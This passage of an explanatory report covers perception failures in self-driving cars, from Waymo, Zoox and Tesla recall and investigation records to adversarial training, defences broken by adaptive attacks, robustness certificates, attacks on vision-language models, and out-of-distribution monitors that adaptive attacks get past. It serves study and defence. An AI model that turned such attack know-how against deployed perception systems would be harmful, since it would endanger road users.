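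The letter lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla points to the enormous distance its fleet drives and concludes that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The mileage doesn't support that conclusion. Even a huge fleet leaves data voids that nobody can list, and the nine crashes happened in conditions NHTSA calls relatively common.

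### Waymo on flooded roads and in closed lanes

A company that recalls a vehicle or its software in the United States has to file a report with NHTSA, so the accounts of the robotaxi cases come mostly from the companies.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics (2026). Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

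The software seems to have recognised the hazard and handled it wrongly, but the word "potentially" in Waymo's description leaves some doubt. If, for example, the software put the chance of impassable water at 30% and the planner stopped only above 50%, either the estimate or the threshold could be at fault. Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This reduces the danger but doesn't show which part was at fault. In early May the company was still developing a final remedy for the 3,791 affected vehicles.

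Waymo's own description of the work-zone cases covers more than one failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo cars entered closed parts of a freeway and mentions other events without counting them. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the software missed or mislabelled them. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

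Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to a failure to recognise the work zone, a planner that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. New software recognises work zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. All the affected cars had it by 29 June. Nobody outside the company will be able to tell which change was responsible if the entries stop.

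Twelve of the 13 entries fell on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the number of independent failures is probably closer to three than to 13.

### School buses before and after a fix

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, about 19 such cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

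In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to how its software predicted other road users' behaviour, not to misclassified buses. The software had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how it made predictions, the software could wrongly treat a car that had correctly yielded to a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the path. Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, and it finished installing a fix in 3,067 vehicles on 17 November.

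The violations continued, and by 1 December Austin had issued its twentieth citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) says it did so because most of the incidents reported during its original investigation happened after the date of the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

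Waymo's explanation may be correct for the early cases but not for the later ones, whose cause NHTSA hasn't established. The NTSB is investigating other cases in which Waymo vehicles passed school buses in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026, and hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

### Zoox and heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas. The smoke hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working, and nobody had yet put out cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

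Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Smoke is hard to place in the four-way division because it is both a thing to recognise and a thing that blocks the view. The cameras may have been unable to see through it, the software may have failed to recognise it as a hazard, or the planner may have treated it as harmless. The late braking shows only that the car eventually responded to something. Neither Zoox's filing nor the title of NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), establishes which of these happened.

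Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but other companies have also had trouble at emergency scenes. The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, had already told robotaxi developers to deal with the problem by the end of July. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* quotes him describing "a clear pattern" that included failures to recognise smoke and flares. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that he also wrote of several robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. These scenes are similar to Waymo's example of a burning vehicle in the road.

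An earlier Zoox recall is easier to classify because the software detected a person and then lost them. In certain rare situations, a stopped or very slow car could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

### Crash rates per mile

Waymo publishes the best-known evidence for the safety of self-driving cars. It says that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR reports both figures and adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. A company spokesperson told CBS News that there was a fivefold reduction in injury crashes of any severity. Outsiders who check such figures generally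 have to rely on the company's mileage data.

These numbers are compatible with the recalls. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault, and the car in the flood was empty, so neither case would count toward a rate of injury crashes. A crash rate is also an average, and like average accuracy, it can look good despite a weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that 1% of human drivers' crashes happen in some unusual setting. If an automated car crashes ten times as often as humans in that setting and 95% less often everywhere else, its overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.15 of the human rate, which is still 85% fewer crashes.

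Comparable figures for Tesla's FSD would measure the system and its driver together, because the driver supervises it and can correct its mistakes. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate any rate.

### Why incident records don't give failure rates

Incident records don't show a classifier's failure rate, because they include neither the total number of failures nor the number of times the classifier could have failed.

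The count of failures is incomplete because most failures have no visible consequence. A car that mislabels a bin as a child may slow briefly and drive on, and nobody files a report. Serious events also go unreported. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. When NHTSA opened the school-bus case after one media report, it judged from Waymo's mileage that earlier incidents were likely (NHTSA, 2025). Counts can also differ with the definition. Waymo linked 12 citations to its software fault, whereas the Austin school district alone counted 20 violations by early December.

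Crash counts also leave out the failures that supervising drivers catch. If every FSD failure in glare that drivers don't catch ends in a crash, nine crashes mean 90 failures at a 90% catch rate and 9,000 at a 99.9% catch rate.

The number of times a car has met a given situation is usually unknown, so one recorded failure could mean one in two encounters or one in two thousand. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, but a mile on an empty road doesn't test how a car treats a stopped school bus. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met, or how many smoke-filled streets Zoox's did.

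The school-bus query shows how easily a count can mislead without this information. Suppose 18 violations occurred in the nine weeks before the fix and 24 in the 16 weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to 1.5, and the rate per bus might have fallen further if the fleet had grown. So if most violations came after the fix, it may still have reduced the problem, but it did not eliminate it.

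### Sorting the cases

A recall means that a company or the regulator has concluded that a product has a safety defect, but it doesn't identify the faulty component. The filings on the flood, the work zones, the school buses and the smoke all leave the field for the cause blank, although the school-bus filing explains the fault elsewhere. Each gives an estimate that 100% of the vehicles have the defect, which means that they all ran the same software, not that they would all fail. The school-bus recall is the clearest example of how a car can perceive a scene correctly and still break the law.

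A filing that describes a wrong response doesn't rule out a classifier error, because the classifier may have assigned too low a probability to the label the planner acted on. Only the Tempe investigation published the labels moment by moment, and it found both a misclassification and a bad response.

No official document on these cases describes a deliberately altered object, so the cases are relevant to data voids and design faults rather than to adversarial examples. The table includes another open case, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, which could be in question even if the software had recognised the child at once.

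| Case | Failure, as far as the record shows | Is the cause public? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Misclassified, then wrong response | Yes, from the NTSB |
| Tesla FSD, nine crashes in poor visibility | Sensor degraded; vehicle ahead missed in at least some crashes | **Not public**; investigation upgraded in March 2026 |
| Waymo, flooded road | Recognised, wrong response | **Not public** |
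| Waymo, Phoenix work zones | Closure signs missed or misclassified | **Not public** |
| Waymo, Bay Area work zones | Not recognised, wrong response, or both | **Not public** |
| Waymo, school buses before the fix | Recognised, wrong response | Yes, but only from Waymo |
| Waymo, school buses after the fix | Unknown | **Not public**; query opened in November 2026 |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | Unknown, possibly none of the four | **Not public**; investigation opened in 2026 |
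| Zoox, heavy smoke | Sensor degraded, smoke missed, or both | **Not public** |
| Zoox, person lying beside the car | Missed after an earlier detection | In part, from Zoox |

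## Training and proofs against small perturbations

Crash and recall records contain no known adversarial examples, so the evidence on defences against them comes from the laboratory. Researchers have mainly tried training networks on adversarial examples, which makes attacks fail more often, and building classifiers for which they can prove that no change to an image up to a set size alters its classification.

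### Training on attacked pictures

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is the highest loss that any change δ within the budget ε can cause on a picture x with the label y. E is the average of this loss over the training pictures, and the minimum is the search for weights θ that make the average small. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed on those pictures. In practice, the training program can only approximate the maximum, which it does by running an attack.

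Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in rounds like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every picture with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves a pixel value by 2 on the 0–255 scale, and no value may end up more than 8 from its original.
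3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels. Their version, called TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the clean picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities for the clean and attacked versions.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Take the next batch and run new attacks, because the weights have changed.

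A round of adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Eleven full training steps would take more, presumably because each attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways. For pictures the network classified correctly, the noise column gives the share of randomly altered copies that the network still classified correctly. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

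| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Right answer kept under noise | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 47.07% | 3 |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Attacked | 83.83% | 46.34% | 94.85% | 30 |

Training on adversarial examples protected against noise better than training on noise did. Training on noise gave no protection against attacks. Both results fit the geometric link between errors under noise and adversarial examples.

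The protection carried over only partly to new pictures. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network was 25 percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on test pictures, which is consistent with the theory that robustness requires more data.

The loss of 11 points in clean accuracy is also large. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network does better than the ordinary one only when attackers alter more than 19% of the pictures. But this comparison understates the value of the training, because an attacker can target a stop sign where an error would be especially dangerous.

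### Defences that failed under better attacks

Many other defences seemed to need less computation and give stronger protection until researchers tested them with well-designed attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They got round seven, and the other two were both forms of adversarial training.

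The seven defenses made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens, and each has a countermeasure.

- **Broken gradients.** Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. The attacker can keep the rounding when testing a picture but leave it out when computing the gradient.
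- **Random gradients.** A defence may resize or crop each picture at random, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs, much as the designers of stop-sign stickers average over many views.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences feed a network's output back into it many times, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous. The attacker rewrites the calculation in a form that avoids the long chain.

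The rule that followed was to test each defence against an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round thirteen later defences, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

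### Robust accuracy and its price

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. This attack is automatic and so does not meet the adaptive rule, which means the leaderboard's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table shows the most robust model on each test, followed by the average loss of clean accuracy across all the models.

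| Test and budget | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Robust accuracy, same model | Average clean loss, all matches | Average clean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
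| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, and both figures for its best model are far lower. A driving system has to distinguish many kinds of sign and object, so the 75.28% on ten classes probably overstates what it could achieve.

The modest-looking average losses in accuracy amount to large increases in error rates. On ImageNet, the robust models misclassify 26.9% of clean pictures on average, compared with about 18.4% for their ordinary counterparts. On CIFAR-10, the robust models make roughly two and a half times as many errors. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that a defence can cause more misread signs than it prevents therefore still applies.

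About half of Bunzel's matches between robust and ordinary models are approximate, though all the ImageNet ones are exact. Bunzel also took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models under the same conditions. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, which may hide some of the loss in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found an 11-point loss in a single small network, but their comparison is cleaner because they trained both versions themselves.

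The leaderboard's latest entries are from 2024. Later work has improved smaller networks, but without approaching the leaderboard's best scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a combined set of attacks by 4.99% on CIFAR-10, with some loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) addresses this trade-off between robust and clean accuracy in networks that reach about 50% robust accuracy with earlier methods.

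Other recent papers report problems that the leaderboard scores do not measure. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on one robust model work well against other robust models. An adversarially trained DenseNet-201 classified 64.10% of clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 46.60% under attacks built on an ordinary model, and to 6.85% under attacks built on an adversarially trained one. Such a low figure suggests that the attacks were larger than those used for the leaderboard, or that the training was weaker. Even so, an attacker could download a published robust model and build attacks on it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers that included 17 from the leaderboard, reports that a good score does not mean a network sorts pictures as people do.

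### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Before the current record, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, which image generators had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, which here mixes performance on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become. The researchers also let B and E depend on how realistic the artificial pictures were.

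The fits suggested that the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of training. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation on more pictures, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger network then reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the old record.

The formula predicted a ceiling near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Getting close to that ceiling would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the 73.71% network needed. Extrapolating that far is risky, and the forecast assumes the same general training method and network design.

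To find out what might make up the remaining 10%, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had made one animal look much like another.

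The small-budget test rests on the assumption that no allowed change alters what a picture shows. By one count, this assumption fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures when an attack on a robust network has a budget of 8/255. Removing those pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

If the three people had classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match may be partly luck. Three members of the research team are a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels square, so a change of 8 can blur an already unclear animal. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people, so the people's accuracy and the predicted ceiling measure different things.

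The record has since risen only to 75.28%, set by a network with the same architecture and an added step that removes small variations in its internal features. AutoAttack isn't tailored to that step, so the gain of about 1.6 points is less certain than it looks.

### A proof from random noise

A certificate covers every change within the allowed size, so it doesn't depend on finding the best attack. The most widely used method for large networks is probably randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer.

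Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority answer can't change as long as the L2 norm of the attacker's change is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

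If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 1% "speed limit", then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

The reason is the same geometry that links noise to attacks. Errors help an attacker most when they all lie beyond a flat boundary. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the picture, a distance of 0.58 here. The picture must therefore move at least that far before half of its noisy copies can be classified as "speed limit".

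How much the 0.58 limit lets each value change depends on how the attacker spreads the change. If it is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the certificate covers a change of at most 0.38 of an 8-bit step per value. The ImageNet leaderboard's budget of 4/255 allows more than ten times that.

Engineers can increase the radius R by adding more noise, but the network then makes more mistakes because it has to recognise noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

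They also couldn't know p₁ exactly, so they estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1% risk of error. At a thousandth of a second per copy, certifying one picture would take 100 seconds. Engineers could do that for a test set before a car goes on sale, but it would be too slow for each frame as the car drives.

### Other proofs

Interval methods track the smallest and largest values that each number in a network could take. If a pixel value can vary between 0.47 and 0.53, the program computes the range of every weighted sum in the first layer, then uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer, and so on. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

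These ranges are often too wide. If two numbers in the network both equal that pixel value, their difference is always zero, but the interval method treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.06 to 0.06. This extra width builds up over many layers until the proof fails even for a robust network. More exact methods track how the numbers depend on each other, but they need far more computation.

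In 2020, Levine and Feizi showed how voting can protect a classifier against stickers. The classifier processes one narrow strip of the picture at a time, and each strip gets one vote. Suppose there are 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, and a sticker 30 pixels wide. The sticker can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. If "stop sign" leads by more than 98 votes, the sticker can't change the result, because each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two. Recognising a sign from a strip is hard, though, so this protection also reduces accuracy.

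### What a certificate leaves out

Each certificate covers only one picture and one set of allowed changes. The 0.58 certificate doesn't cover a black sticker of even 10 by 10 pixels on a white part of a sign, because the sticker changes 300 colour values from 1 to 0, an L2 norm of about 17. Fog that brightens every value in the picture by 0.1 has a norm of about 39. The voting method covers a sticker of the stated size, but not a larger one or the same sticker combined with fog.

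The certificate does not show whether a change outside the certified radius is harmless, so engineers need other tests for weather, glare and new viewpoints.

A certificate proves only that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so it can't rule out a wrong label for an object missing from the training data. If a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a mattress picture "pedestrian", the formula certifies that wrong label with the same radius of 0.58. In tests, researchers count only certified answers that are also correct, but a car on the road has no correct label to compare with.

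### Vision-language models and borrowed attacks

Some researchers hope that vision-language models will make special training unnecessary. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) retrained six such models to name traffic signs, find cars, and choose whether to steer left, right or straight on. They compared the models with conventional networks under attacks from earlier work: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles.

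Shadows cut the accuracy of ViT-small, a conventional sign classifier, from 96.20% to 23.12%. The accuracy of NVILA-8B, a vision-language model, fell from 99.04% to 86.04%, and on the other two tasks it fell by less than half a percentage point. Adversarial training raised ViT-small's accuracy on shadowed signs to 60% but cut its accuracy on clean signs to 68%.

The study's headline figure is an average loss of under 8% for the vision-language models. Its detailed results show a slightly larger loss of 8.3 to 8.7 points over all models and tasks, and a loss of 8.6 to 15.8 points for signs when each model handles a single task.

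A more serious weakness is that MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't report optimising any of the attacks against the vision-language models. The road patch, for example, came from work on conventional lane-centering networks. Their experiment therefore measures how well attacks transfer from one kind of network to another, and transferred attacks often failed in the production-car tests. Under the rule adopted after defences were broken in 2018, the experiment can't establish that the models are inherently robust.

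Ordinary vision-language models did very badly when researchers did adapt the attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists results for LLaVA-v1.5, from a model family that MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested. Under white-box attacks with a budget of 4/255, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 0% on two sets of questions about pictures, while Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, a version with extensive adversarial training, scored 61.0% and 32.4%.

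Even attacks designed against other models can work if those models are suitable. McDonald and colleagues used 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool commercial vision-language models. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B classified 63.5% of the originals correctly but 27.0% of the altered versions, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 13.0%. The resistance in the driving study was probably due in good part to the choice of attacks.

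### More computation at run time

Language models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first, so researchers have tested whether this also helps them resist attacks. An OpenAI team (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning sharply reduced the success of many text attacks. On the same 200 altered pictures, however, more reasoning cut the attack success rate against OpenAI's o1 model only from 46% to 39%.

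McDonald, Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked picture. They gave three related models the 200 altered pictures, each with 30 possible answers.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
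| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The researchers found statistically significant gains only for the two adversarially trained models. But the three gains were 13, 19 and 22 pictures, and differences that small are weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

The contrast was clearer in a white-box experiment where the attacker tried to make a model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture, while the prompt stated the true answer and told the model to trust the text over the picture. Stating the answer five times raised the average number of steps for a successful attack from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. This supports the idea that extra computation helps more when training has already made the model robust. However, a car approaching a stop sign has no trustworthy text stating that the sign is there.

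A car's perception software also has to work quickly, typically in under 100 milliseconds according to MohajerAnsari and colleagues. On a server-grade processor, NVILA took 80 milliseconds per picture and LLaVA-7B took 851. A car at 30 mph travels more than 11 metres in 851 milliseconds. Those times are for short answers, but the reasoning in McDonald and colleagues' test could run to 500 tokens (word fragments) per picture. A slow robot arm could perhaps wait that long before it moves.

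## Recognising unfamiliar input and checking one sensor against another

A certificate can guarantee that a classifier keeps labelling a mattress "pedestrian", but it can't reveal that the mattress doesn't belong to any of the classifier's categories. Developers therefore look for other checks, such as a runtime monitor, which tests during operation whether the car's perception output is reliable. Another check is a second type of sensor that fails in different ways from the camera.

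### How a monitor scores a picture

A monitor computes a number for each picture and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar pictures, then count how many unfamiliar pictures it misses.

The oldest common rule uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) takes the highest softmax probability as the score and treats low values as a warning. With a CIFAR-10 network, a familiar picture scored higher than a photograph of an unrelated scene 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities themselves were misleading, since a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The rule works only if unfamiliar pictures get somewhat lower confidence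 than familiar ones. It can't separate the child from the mattress in the earlier softmax example, because both had a top probability of 0.844.

A second rule measures distance in feature space. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. The monitor stores the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how widely the features vary within classes. For a new picture with features φ, it computes

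d = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

for every class and keeps the smallest result. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily where the features normally vary little. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a picture lies 2 away from the nearest class average on both. The first feature adds (2/2)² = 1 to the distance and the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16.

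Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the Mahalanobis distance rule fails on some networks because the length (norm) of the feature vector varies too much. Plain images, such as all-black ones, can produce short vectors that score as familiar. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance largely fixed this. Their comparison covered 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images.

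| Rule | Unfamiliar pictures missed, average |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, lengths equalised | 34.9% |

The best network brought the last figure down to 17.7%.

A third rule trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) gives the usual formula for a yes-or-no question,

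MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the probability from network m, M is the number of networks, p̄ is their average, and H measures how uncertain a probability is. If two networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.37. If both give 0.5, it is zero, because they are unsure but agree.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), an ensemble of networks was trained on digits and tested on letters. Its predictions became less certain as the researchers added more networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

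Agreement between networks isn't evidence that they are correct if they share a blind spot. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about engineering simulations. Vassilev and colleagues used the spread of their five detectors' stop-sign probabilities as a proxy for uncertainty. On the 25 mph approach, all five missed the sign, so the spread must have been near zero and would have given no warning.

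*Logit Disagreement* (2025) describes disagreement scores as promising but not optimal and notes that feature-based scores have done better. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a monitor trained to predict collision risk beat four ensemble scores on two driving planners. The comparison put the ensembles at a disadvantage because their members shared the same perception modules, so disagreement could arise only in later steps.

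### Near misses and road scenes

*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes current methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures as highly effective when the pictures are very different from the known classes, but worse when they look similar.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from 655 pictures that ImageNet's compilers had wrongly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes. One picture, labelled "electric ray", shows a small fish called a Denison barb. On the same network, the best of 21 detectors for each test missed 1.2% of the unfamiliar pictures in a test using plants, 16.9% in an earlier, carefully checked test, and 65.0% in the new one. No other conventional network did much better. The test is deliberately hard, since people had already mislabelled every picture in it.

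Vision-language models missed fewer objects outside the 1,000 classes when the researchers gave them a list of about 19,600 plausible names for such objects. The best model missed 51.3% with this list, but only 6.0% with the correct names. It could evidently tell these objects apart, but developers can't supply names for objects they haven't foreseen.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors on street scenes. On real pictures of lost cargo and other road hazards, three scores based on a segmentation network's output were little better than chance at telling unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. A monitor that used features from Grounding DINO, a large model trained on varied pictures, missed 16% of the unfamiliar scenes.

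The same monitor missed 2% of scenes with artificially inserted objects. It missed 35% of real rainy scenes but almost none with artificial raindrops on the lens. Another model showed the opposite pattern for objects, missing 23% of the real hazards and 53% of the inserted ones. A good result on artificial scenes therefore doesn't show how well a monitor will work on a road.

Unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily dangerous. A monitor set up on German streets flagged essentially every picture from Indian roads as unfamiliar. When Keser and colleagues discarded the least familiar three quarters of those pictures, a segmentation network's overlap score rose from 43.6% to 49.4%, but discarding that many frames would be impractical in a moving car.

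Monitors can also check for adversarial examples, though an attacker who knows how the monitor works can search for a change that fools both the monitor and the classifier. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, acknowledge that such adaptive attacks get past many detectors. Their own small study gives no clear detection rate. One version's accuracy varied between 70% and 100% from one training pass to the next, which suggests they used very few test images.

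### One real alarm in 527

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar frames with a 5% false alarm rate. In a million frames:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are familiar, and it flags 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about one in 527, are real. At 30 frames per second, the monitor would raise about 1.5 false alarms per second. A car that braked at each one would hardly move, and the cars behind might hit it.

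Few monitors detect 95% of hard cases, as this example assumes. The best conventional network on the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues detected 35.6%, and at that rate only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real.

For half the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 95% of unfamiliar frames, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 familiar frames. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the rate to one in 8,000 if false alarms were independent. But an odd-looking building stays in view for many frames, so false alarms are correlated over time and the reduction would be smaller.

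### When no amount of data is enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that in some settings even a better algorithm with more training data can't solve this. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, is an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best available detector as its familiar training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

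The problem is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a monitor measures only a vehicle's length. A fifth of the familiar vehicles are 10 to 12 metres long, and half the vehicles it will measure are unfamiliar.

- If the unfamiliar vehicles are all 30-metre trams, the best monitor accepts vehicles of 10 to 12 metres and makes no errors.
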